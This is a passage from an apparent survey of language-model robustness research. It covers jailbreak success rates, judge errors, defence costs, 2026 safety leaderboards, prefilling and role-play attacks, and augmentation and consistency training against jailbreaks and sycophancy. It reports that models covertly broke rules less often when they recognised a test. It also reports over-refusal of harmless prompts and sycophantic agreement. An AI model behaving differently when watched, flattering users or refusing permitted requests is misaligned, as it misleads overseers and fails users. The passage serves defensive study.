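For 50 attempts, this gives $1 - 0.986^{50}$, or about 51%, for GPT-6.2 Astra and $1 - 0.943^{50}$, or about 95%, for Gemini 4 Neon.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. An average of 1.4% could come from any of the following patterns:

| How the failures are spread over requests | Failed after 1 attempt | Failed within 50 attempts |
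|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1.4% chance each time | 1.4% | 51% |
| One request in ten has a 14% chance, the rest none | 1.4% | 10% |
| 1.4% of requests fail every time, the rest never | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The independent calculation gives the highest possible figure for a given average, as long as each request's chance stays the same from one attempt to the next. In the last row, repeating an attempt doesn't help the attacker, but about one request in 71 gets a harmful answer every time. If that request is dangerous, this could be worse than a small risk spread evenly across all requests. The average doesn't show this difference, so testers should also publish results for each request.

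A human attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often on later attempts, so even a calculation that assumes independent attempts with the same chance of success can be too low.

Some data show that attacks succeed unevenly. Xu and colleagues tried 13 attacks on 12 harmful questions, with ten prompts for each combination. In 88 of the 156 combinations, the measured variation was zero, so either all ten prompts succeeded or all ten failed. Success was also uneven in Gray Swan's contests. In one set of its figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards, but only 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at least once. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, about three quarters of people would succeed within 50 messages. Skill probably explains some of the difference, but many participants may have sent only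 a few messages.

### Errors by the judge

According to Rando and colleagues, judge models cause three problems. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack on the chat model can also disrupt the judge, so that it marks a harmful reply as harmless. And a defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge scores well almost automatically, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful replies.

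Xu and colleagues compared the verdicts of several automated judges with human labels. A system in which several models assess each reply gave an attack success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, was off by 8.33 points, and a general model asked for a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66. Some judges reacted to superficial cues, such as a reply beginning with "sure", or misread harmful content in a fictional story. The most accurate system used 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard.

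A judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of replies are truly harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The measured attack success rate is then about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded failures are harmless replies. A difference of one or two percentage points between leading models could come entirely from the judge's errors.

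Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much the choice of judge can change a ranking. In November 2026 they sent 250 adversarial prompts to each of seven small open-weight models, with one attempt per prompt. A judge model labelled replies as harmful, partly harmful, refusals or confused. A simpler program searched for refusal phrases and counted nearly everything else as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

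| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks the most vulnerable under the phrase search and the least vulnerable when only fully harmful replies count. Much of this difference arises because the program recognised refusals such as "I can't" only when they were written with a straight apostrophe. At least 49 of the 102 successful attacks it recorded against this model were actually refusals.

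The judge model, Phi-4-14B, was also one of the seven models under test, and it was given only the first 500 characters of each reply. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The strictest column is also based on very few replies (0.4% is a single reply). The study therefore doesn't establish which model is safest, but it is good evidence that a ranking needs a validated judge.

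### Measuring what a defence costs

A defence needs more than a lower ASR to be useful. Xu and colleagues propose a set of measures called Security Cube, with three for defences. The defence success rate is the share of previously successful attacks that the defence removes. If the ASR is $\alpha$ without the defence and $\alpha_d$ with it, the rate is

$$\frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

A fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9% and a fall from 10% to 1% are both 90% reductions, so a reader also needs the original ASR. Utility change is the model's score on ordinary tasks with the defence minus its score without it. Overhead is the extra text, time and memory that the defence uses.

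They tested five defences on two older open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. SelfReminder adds a safety instruction to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. LlamaGuard screens the user's input with a separate model, and Hidden State Guard checks activations for signs of an attack. Aligner rewrites the finished reply. CircuitBreaker fine-tunes the chat model to disrupt its activations when they lead towards harmful output. The success rates below are simple averages over the 13 attacks.

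| Defence | Defence success, Mistral-7B | Defence success, Llama-3-8B | Extra tokens | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 |
| LlamaGuard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 |
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 |
| CircuitBreaker | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 |

Hidden State Guard did best on average on both models, but it stopped only 32% to 46% of otherwise successful attacks that used several turns, and 20% to 49% of those that used translation. On Mistral-7B, the multi-turn attack still worked about half the time. LlamaGuard stopped none of the otherwise successful attempts by two automated attacks on Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues say that defences based on activations need testing against attackers who know about them and adapt.

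SelfReminder's effectiveness depended heavily on the model it protected. Niloy and Rahaman got a better result with a similar reminder on Mistral-7B, cutting the attack success rate from 50% to 10%, but they used only 20 prompts and the flawed phrase search.

On mathematics, logic and factual questions, SelfReminder, LlamaGuard and Hidden State Guard caused little or no loss of accuracy. CircuitBreaker caused a small drop, and Aligner sometimes rewrote correct answers into wrong ones. These tasks do not resemble harmful requests, so a defence could refuse every harmless question about poisons or computer security and still score well on them. A test such as XSTest would detect those refusals.

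### Public leaderboards in 2026

Several organisations now each use a single method to test leading models, so their results are easier to compare than developers' own figures. FAR.AI estimates how much a jailbreak costs. Timm and colleagues tested four models in the week of 13 July 2026, using attacks built from 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

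| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

This is strong evidence that some developers had much better safeguards than others. Safeguards also improved unevenly within one company. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal jailbreaks for biology that experts found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other area.

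The zeros are weaker evidence, because if none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues also tested only static attacks, excluding those that keep adjusting to the model's replies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that somebody did find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not its market price.

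Attackers' effort can also be measured by how long they take to break a system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every leading system they tried. Breaking biological safeguards took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

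Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests cover newer models and more of them, 54 in total, and measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the November 2026 biological test, that rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's zeros, which count only universal attacks. An attack that works on half of all requests would raise the single-attempt rate but would not count as universal.

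Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects attacks through public contests. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, the attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contestants can adapt to each model's replies, so the contests are closer to real attacks than a fixed list of prompts. The results depend on who takes part and how much effort they put into each model.

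These rates don't measure how harmful the successful attacks were. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use.

The newest leaderboard also measures how often models answer harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index for 56 models, which combines four existing public tests with a new one for common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same type of harm, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids much of the disagreement about what a model should refuse.

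A single score makes models easy to compare, but it can hide whether a model lost points by helping attackers or by refusing harmless users. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models without any safety filter. This matches what an attacker would face, but it means that a commercial model's advantage may come from a filter rather than the model itself.

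### Models that recognise a test

Relying on any of these results means assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which it might not if it can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better.

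Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, studied whether models secretly broke rules while carrying out tasks. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They broke fewer rules when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more when the researchers weakened it. A low rate of rule-breaking in such a test may therefore understate how often models would break rules in real use.

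The effect on jailbreak tests is less clear, because that study did not measure jailbreaks. A real attacker's request for help with a weapon looks much like a tester's, so a model that becomes more careful with one will probably become more careful with the other. The problem seems more likely to affect prompt injection tests, because an artificial inbox with five emails and obviously invented names looks different from a real one. A model that is suspicious of the artificial inbox may still follow a hidden instruction in a real one.

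A model may recognise a test by its style even if the test items are kept private. Testers can reduce that risk by building tests from real conversations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes when they remove the artificial details.

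## Data augmentation

When tests show that typos or unusual wording make a model fail, the most direct remedy is to train the model on such inputs. Data augmentation does this by altering existing training examples to make new ones. It takes little effort and needs no new training method. The usual objection is that a model may learn to handle only the alterations its developers thought of.

### How augmentation works

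A developer starts with a training example, such as an instruction to summarise an article, paired with a good summary. A program or another language model then changes the instruction by adding typos, dropping or shuffling words, paraphrasing, translating or switching to a new format. The developer usually keeps the original response, because the new instruction should mean the same thing. If the new instruction requires a different response, such as an answer in another language, someone has to write or generate one. The developer then trains the model on both the original and new examples.

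In the notation of the earlier formulas, augmentation looks for the model with the lowest value of

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \; \ell[f(t(x)), y]$$

Here $t$ is a change picked at random from a collection $\mathcal{T}$, which includes leaving the input alone. This is an average over changes, so a low value does not guarantee a low robust risk.

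The formula also assumes that the correct answer $y$ stays the same after every change, but some changes alter it. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, illustrate their altered prompts with a programming problem. The original asks whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold, so one close pair is enough. The altered version asks the program to check that any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold, which most naturally means that every pair must be close. The tests that grade the code stayed the same, so a program that followed the new wording would fail them. Training on a mismatch like this teaches a model to disregard what the instruction says.

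### Noisy instructions and code prompts

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, combined three public data sets into one of 122,806 instructions with responses. They altered instructions in six ways: removing function words such as "the", or shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words. They left the responses and any accompanying text unchanged. They then fine-tuned four base models on versions of the data with different shares of altered instructions, from none to all.

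The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the two extremes when every test instruction contained noise of the same six kinds. MMLU tests general knowledge and BBH tests reasoning.

| Model | MMLU, clean training | MMLU, noisy training | BBH, clean training | BBH, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
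| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Most of the gains are below one point. The largest, for Qwen2.5-7B on BBH, only made up for what the model had lost in clean fine-tuning, since the base model had scored 54.9. Noise still lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-70B by 5.8 points after noisy training, compared with 6.7 after clean training. But noisy training did little or no harm to performance on clean instructions, so it was at least a low-risk precaution.

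The study's mathematics results are harder to use. After training without noise, Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.6% when a quarter of the test instructions were noisy and 44.6% when all of them were. More noise should not help that much, so the scoring is probably faulty.

Some of the remaining losses are unavoidable because the noise changed the question. In one BBH item, the noise replaced "correct" with "following", so the question asked which sentence had "the following adjective order" but gave no order.

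In a further experiment, Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on instructions with all their words shuffled. It did about as well on normal tests as a copy trained on normal instructions. They suggest that the model can infer the task from the accompanying text. If so, heavy noise could train a model to rely less on its instructions, and this would not show up in tests where the task is obvious from the context.

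Liu and colleagues did a similar study on code. They changed the descriptions of 30,087 programming tasks but left the solution code unchanged. Their nine kinds of change included typos, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back. They used five small base models, but count six because they used one in two numerical precisions. Training each of the six on 33 versions of the data produced 198 fine-tuned models, which they tested on 588 Python problems.

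The main measure is relative degradation, the share of its original score that a model loses when the prompts change. A fall from 50% to 40%, for example, is a degradation of 20%. Training on altered prompts usually reduced this figure by about 4% to 6% compared with training on unaltered ones, but it also lowered scores on ordinary problems by about 1% to 3%.

Lower accuracy on ordinary problems can account for part of the reduction in degradation. If the model in the example dropped from 50% to 48% on ordinary problems and stayed at 40% on altered ones, its degradation would fall from 20% to 16.7% even though it had not improved on either kind. A developer who expects messy prompts should therefore compare the scores on altered problems directly.

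### Stronger evidence from robots

The clearest success for augmentation is in robots, not chat models. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model and takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. They ran all the tests in simulation. Their main version had learned ten tasks, each with one fixed instruction. It succeeded 85.6% of the time with those exact instructions and 47.6% with paraphrases.

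The researchers trained the model further on the same demonstrations, replacing the ten original instructions with 210 paraphrases. A control copy received the same amount of extra training with the original instructions. Success on paraphrases rose to 83.6% with augmentation but only to 50.8% in the control, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new wording. A second training run gave similar results. With the original instructions, both copies did slightly worse than before (81.6% and 82.8%), though these drops could be due to chance.

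Li and colleagues also checked whether the robot still used its instructions after augmentation. They gave it the instruction for a different task and measured how often it still completed the task the scene was set up for. It did so 2.8% of the time after augmentation and 2.4% before, so it was still relying on the instruction.

Adding a consistency term, which penalizes the model for acting differently on two wordings of the same instruction, produced no measurable improvement over augmentation alone.

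One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used in the tests changed the task, although a judge model had passed them all. Leaving out those 78 made little difference to the measured drop in performance from rewording.

The gain was far larger than in the language studies, probably because OpenVLA had seen only one wording of each task. Chat models have already trained on many wordings, so they have less to gain. The same study offers some support for this, since a stronger robot model lost only 10.4 points to paraphrases on the one set of tasks where rewording clearly hurt it. Augmentation removed that gap, but the further training lowered the model's success with the original instructions by about 3 points, whether or not the training included paraphrases.

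### Teaching a model to keep refusing

Augmentation for safety often changes the responses as well as the requests. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that has learned to open with "I cannot" may still give harmful help if its reply begins another way. In a prefilling attack, the attacker bypasses the refusal by writing the start of the reply.

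One proposed remedy is to train the model on replies that start out harmful and then break off into a refusal. The length of the harmful part varied, so the model learned to stop at different points. On a Llama 2 chat model, this training made prefilling attacks, which supply the start of a harmful reply, much less successful. Because these attacks resemble the training data, automated attacks that the data did not contain were a better test of generalisation. The method helped against those too, though less.

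Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, tried to achieve the same result without training on harmful replies. They had a strong model, Qwen3-Max, invent a kind and honest character and answer about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires as that character. Qwen3-Max then turned those questions into everyday situations and responded to them as the character. The final data also included 240 refusals in the character's voice. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal amount of text from ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests.

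In the table, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply under prefilling. Each request was tried once, and a judge model classified the replies. The last two columns show how often the models fully answered harmless prompts from XSTest. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Prefilling ASR, plain refusals | Prefilling ASR, role-based data | Harmless prompts answered, plain refusals | Harmless prompts answered, role-based data |
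|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 65.1 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.3 | 19.6 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| LRC-4B | 12.7 | 5.0 | 49.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.2 | 28.6 | 26.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 | 1.9 | 56.8 | 66.4 |

The role-based data was clearly better for the first four models, which had no prior instruction tuning. Its benefit is doubtful for the last two, which already had some safety training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct became more vulnerable than it was before either kind of training, when its rate was 22.5%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 2.0%, so the role-based data only avoided the harm that plain refusals caused.

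Prefilling was a held-out test, because no training example began with a supplied opening. The researchers also held out about half of the topics in their two collections of harmful requests, and a third collection, AdvBench, did not overlap with the training data. The held-out topics may have been easier, though. On one of the two collections, Qwen2.5-3B failed less often on them than on topics it had trained on, even after plain refusal training.

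Over-refusal was severe in all the models, and even the best one fully answered only two thirds of the harmless prompts. The everyday situations reduced over-refusal. When Pang and colleagues left them out, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma2-2B fully answered fell from 42.0% to 9.6%. But its prefilling ASR also fell, from 23.3% to 4.4%, so the everyday situations that made this model more helpful also made it much more vulnerable to prefilling attacks.

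### Trick questions as safety data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, used training data mostly unrelated to safety. They collected 72,000 "cunning" questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online community, each with a false premise, a play on words or some other trap. One question of this type asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking seems sensible, but the car has to be there. The researchers hoped that a model that learned to spot such traps would also notice a harmful request inside a harmless-looking one.

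During training, the model wrote its own answers while a copy that had been told about the trap guided its choice of words. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 safety examples, half harmful requests and half sensitive but harmless ones. They compared it with a model trained only on the safety examples.

The attack success rate fell in all nine combinations of three models and three jailbreak tests, by an average of 12 percentage points. This rate counts replies that a judge model labelled unsafe or controversial. For Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak, it fell from 65% to 41%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by 0.8 to 2 percentage points, to between 8% and 9%.

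The safety examples contained no jailbreaks, so the attacks were new to the models at that stage. However, 681 of the cunning questions concerned safety, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment without them. They also didn't train a control on 72,000 ordinary questions by the same method, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the questions being cunning. They ran each setting only once.

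Their analysis of the models' written reasoning gives further reason to doubt the proposed explanation. After safety training, models with and without cunning data recognised the real request about equally often, but those with cunning data applied a safety rule before planning a harmful answer 14 to 16 points more often. The cunning data had apparently improved the models' responses to harmful requests they recognised more than their ability to see through disguises. This fits the earlier finding that models' activations can distinguish harmful requests in languages where the models seldom refuse them.

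Before any safety examples were added, cunning training lowered two models' scores on the coding test HumanEval by 4.9 and 6.7 points, although averages over five reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points. The benefit was also much smaller when cunning data was added to a stronger safety method. The average attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 15.1%, and two of the nine results got worse.

### Adding safety data earlier

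Fine-tuning a model on data without refusals can weaken its earlier safety behaviour. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Safety Mid-Training* by adding safety data between pretraining and instruction tuning. They started with about 185,000 prompts, 77% of them harmless. For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document about the request, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering, and then wrote its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removed poor examples, and the base model trained on the rest, about 200 million tokens.

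Mid-training cut the average attack success rate for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 25.4% to 4.9%. After further fine-tuning on general examples with no safety data, the rate was 5.1%, compared with 11.6% for a copy that had skipped mid-training. The smaller versions also kept most of their advantage. Accuracy on general tasks rose too, though part of that gain may only reflect that a base model isn't trained to answer questions.

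The timing of the reasoning examples seems to matter. Attacks on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 22.8% of the time when the examples were part of ordinary fine-tuning and 7.5% of the time when the same examples were part of mid-training.

These tests were less strictly held out than the jailbreaks in the cunning study. Zhao and colleagues removed all test items from the training data and excluded two tests from their averages because those tests shared sources with the training prompts. But a quarter of the harmful training prompts used jailbreak techniques, such as role-play and coded language, that also appear in the remaining tests. Even after this training, the 4-billion-parameter model failed on 20% of WildJailbreak, one of the two excluded tests.

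The proportion of harmful prompts had a large effect on over-refusal. With no harmful prompts, 47% of attacks on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded. With only harmful prompts, none did, but the model refused 88% of harmless XSTest prompts. The best compromise tested was a quarter harmful prompts, at which fewer than 9% of attacks succeeded and the model refused fewer than 10% of harmless prompts. The method also takes more work than ordinary fine-tuning. Generating and filtering the data took three to five days per model on four graphics processors, and training the largest model took nearly 14 hours.

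### Changes the designers did not think of

The two language studies don't show whether augmentation helps with kinds of change that were absent from training. Alajrami and colleagues tested on the same six kinds of noise they had used in training. Liu and colleagues also matched their tests to the training data, so a model trained on typos was tested on typos and other changes to letters, but not on paraphrases.

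The robot study does test it. The table shows how many percentage points OpenVLA's success changed when a reworded instruction replaced the original one.

| Kind of rewording | In the training data? | Before augmentation | After augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | Yes | −14.8 | +0.8 |
| Restructured sentences | Yes | −48.0 | −2.4 |
| Polite phrases and filler words | No | −28.0 | +2.0 |
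| Typos and changed capitals | No | −28.8 | −6.8 |

The improvement carried over almost completely to polite phrasing, and training on paraphrases removed about three quarters of the loss from typos, so the objection is too strong for ordinary variation in wording. But language models from one company wrote all the paraphrases, including those kept out of training, so real people's wording could be harder.

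Wang and colleagues put the objection in mathematical form, using a simplified linear picture of a model. Let $D$ be the average amount by which disguising a request changes the model's internal representation of it. In condensed form, their result is

$$D \le \rho\,(K\cos\alpha + L\sin\alpha)$$

$\rho$ is the size of the disguise's change to the surface of the text. The angle $\alpha$ is 0° if training covered changes in that direction and 90° if it covered none. $K$ shrinks as the model gets better at recognizing the traps in its training data, while $L$ is its sensitivity to other kinds of changes. Only $K$ matters at 0°, so good training keeps the representation stable, but only $L$ matters at 90°, and training may not have reduced it. Nobody has measured these quantities in the trained models, so the formula explains when augmentation could generalize but can't be used to predict whether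 it will.

Attackers have good reason to look for disguises near 90°. The three safety studies from 2026 show that augmentation can help against some unfamiliar jailbreaks. Because they used only static attacks, they don't show how long it would keep working against someone who knew about it and kept trying. Developers can add examples of a particular disguise only after somebody has thought of it, as with the past-tense jailbreak.

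## Consistency training

Consistency training uses a model's own responses as training targets. If the model already answers a plain prompt well, its developer can train it to respond the same way when the prompt also contains text that shouldn't affect the answer. Data augmentation also needs a good response for each altered prompt, but usually takes it from an existing data set.

A common target of consistency training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat it as a failure of robustness, because a user's opinion doesn't change the answer to a factual question. For example, a model that answers A to "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5" may switch to B if the prompt first mentions that a maths expert usually answers B. Similarly, many jailbreaks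 get a model to answer a harmful request by surrounding it with a role-play, though the model refuses the same request when a user makes it directly. In both cases, the model's response to the plain prompt is a good guide to how it should respond to the longer one, so nobody has to write a new response.

### Matching responses or activations

Irpan and colleagues compared two methods. Output consistency training, which Chua and colleagues had introduced in 2024, starts by having the model write a response $y$ to the plain prompt. The developer then fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the altered prompt, by minimising

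$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p_{\text{altered}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid p_{\text{altered}})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the response $y$ to the altered prompt. In the example, the model learns to give its earlier answer, A, when the prompt mentions the expert. This is data augmentation with responses that the current model has just generated. When good responses to every altered input are already available, training on them makes the model consistent without a separate consistency term. This may be why adding one gave no measurable benefit in the robot study.

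Activation consistency training was new. To see whether it could work, the researchers first copied a small model's activations on the plain prompt into its processing of the altered one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at a single layer raised the figure to only 65%. This isn't practical in use, because nobody can strip the misleading text out of every incoming prompt, so the method trains the model to produce similar activations on its own. It minimises

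$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{altered}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{plain}}) \right\|^2\right]$$

$h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the list of activations at token position $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ is the fixed set of weights from before training. The formula takes the squared distance between the two lists and averages it over all layers and over the positions in the prompts' shared ending. In the example, the shared ending is the whole question with its options, because the hint comes first. If the hint came last, the prompts would share only the markers that end the user's turn, leaving far fewer positions to match.

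### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested four open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off. For sycophancy, they trained the models on multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer, then tested them on questions from MMLU. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model did not pick the user's wrong answer. The last column shows results for models trained on stored responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

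| Model | Before training | Output consistency | Activation consistency | Stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 81.4 |

Both consistency methods improved every Gemma model's score by about 10 to 15 points, and accuracy on the unaltered questions changed by at most 2.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and its small gain from activation consistency could be due to chance.

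For jailbreaks, the researchers added several kinds of jailbreak text to requests from HarmBench. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. The attack success rate (ASR) is for fixed jailbreak prompts and is averaged over ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, and WildguardTest. A judge model decided which answers were harmful. The last column is the average for harmless prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak.

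| Training | ASR on ClearHarm | Average ASR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| Output consistency | 2.9 | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Activation consistency | 52.2 | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| Both at once | not reported | 6.6 | 75.7 |
| Stored responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2 | 12.6 | 85.1 |

Output consistency stopped most of these attacks, but the model then answered only 75.5% of the harmless prompts. The two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 items, so the plausible range is wide, from 66.5% to 83.8%. Still, the drop in harmless prompts answered on WildJailbreak alone, from 98.1% to 73.1%, is too large to be chance. The jailbreak training data contained no harmless requests, and the researchers expect that adding some would reduce the over-refusal.

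Combining the methods brought no gain. Activation consistency had a very small weight in its best setting, so the output training may have outweighed its effect. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, later tried alternating between methods and applying them one after another, and also found no benefit.

### Fresh and stored responses

Developers often reuse a data set of good responses from an earlier project. Irpan and colleagues argue that such data can go stale in two ways. The developer's rules for the model may have changed, so the old responses would teach an outdated policy. Or the responses may come from a weaker model, so training on them would make the new model worse. Consistency training avoids both problems by generating new responses each time.

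The first advantage follows from how the method works, as long as the current model follows the current rules. The evidence for the second is mixed. On sycophancy, fresh responses were clearly better than stored ones for four of the five models and tied with them on the smallest. Training on the stored responses, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, also cut the MMLU accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 90.3% to 66.4%. On jailbreaks, the stored responses came from the previous generation of Google's models, and neither kind was consistently better. For Gemma 3 4B, stored responses brought the ClearHarm ASR down to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for fresh ones, but the model refused more harmless prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, fresh responses gave the lower ASR but more refusals of harmless prompts.

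The two experiments used stored responses of very different quality, so the results are better evidence against copying a much weaker model than against reusing data in general. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with stored jailbreak responses for all three models tested.

Fresh responses also become fixed once training starts. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had the model write new responses to the altered prompts throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model, given the plain prompt, scored each token by how likely it was to write that token itself. Average sycophancy across three models fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for ordinary output consistency.

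The difference in side effects was larger. Ordinary output consistency training against jailbreaks reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to single-digit scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. Training with continually renewed responses preserved much more of the model's ability, but it requires more computation because the model has to write new responses at every step.

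### Replications and adaptive attacks

Later work has not settled whether output consistency or activation consistency works better against jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues tested both on five open-weight models and added two methods that match other internal quantities, one of which matches attention (how much each token draws on earlier ones). Attention matching and activation consistency reduced jailbreaks about equally, though attention matching did best on average. On Gemma 3 27B, the ClearHarm ASR was 49% before output consistency training and 51% after it. Irpan and colleagues had cut it from 76.4% to 11.0% with the same method, base model and source of harmful requests. The two groups used different training data and fine-tuning set-ups, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but a developer can't assume the original result will carry over.

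All of those attacks were static. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. They studied five models that write out their reasoning before answering. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on nearly every harmful request. Activation consistency brought the attacker's success rate close to zero on three of the models, while output consistency was less reliable. The two methods performed about equally well on gpt-oss-20b.

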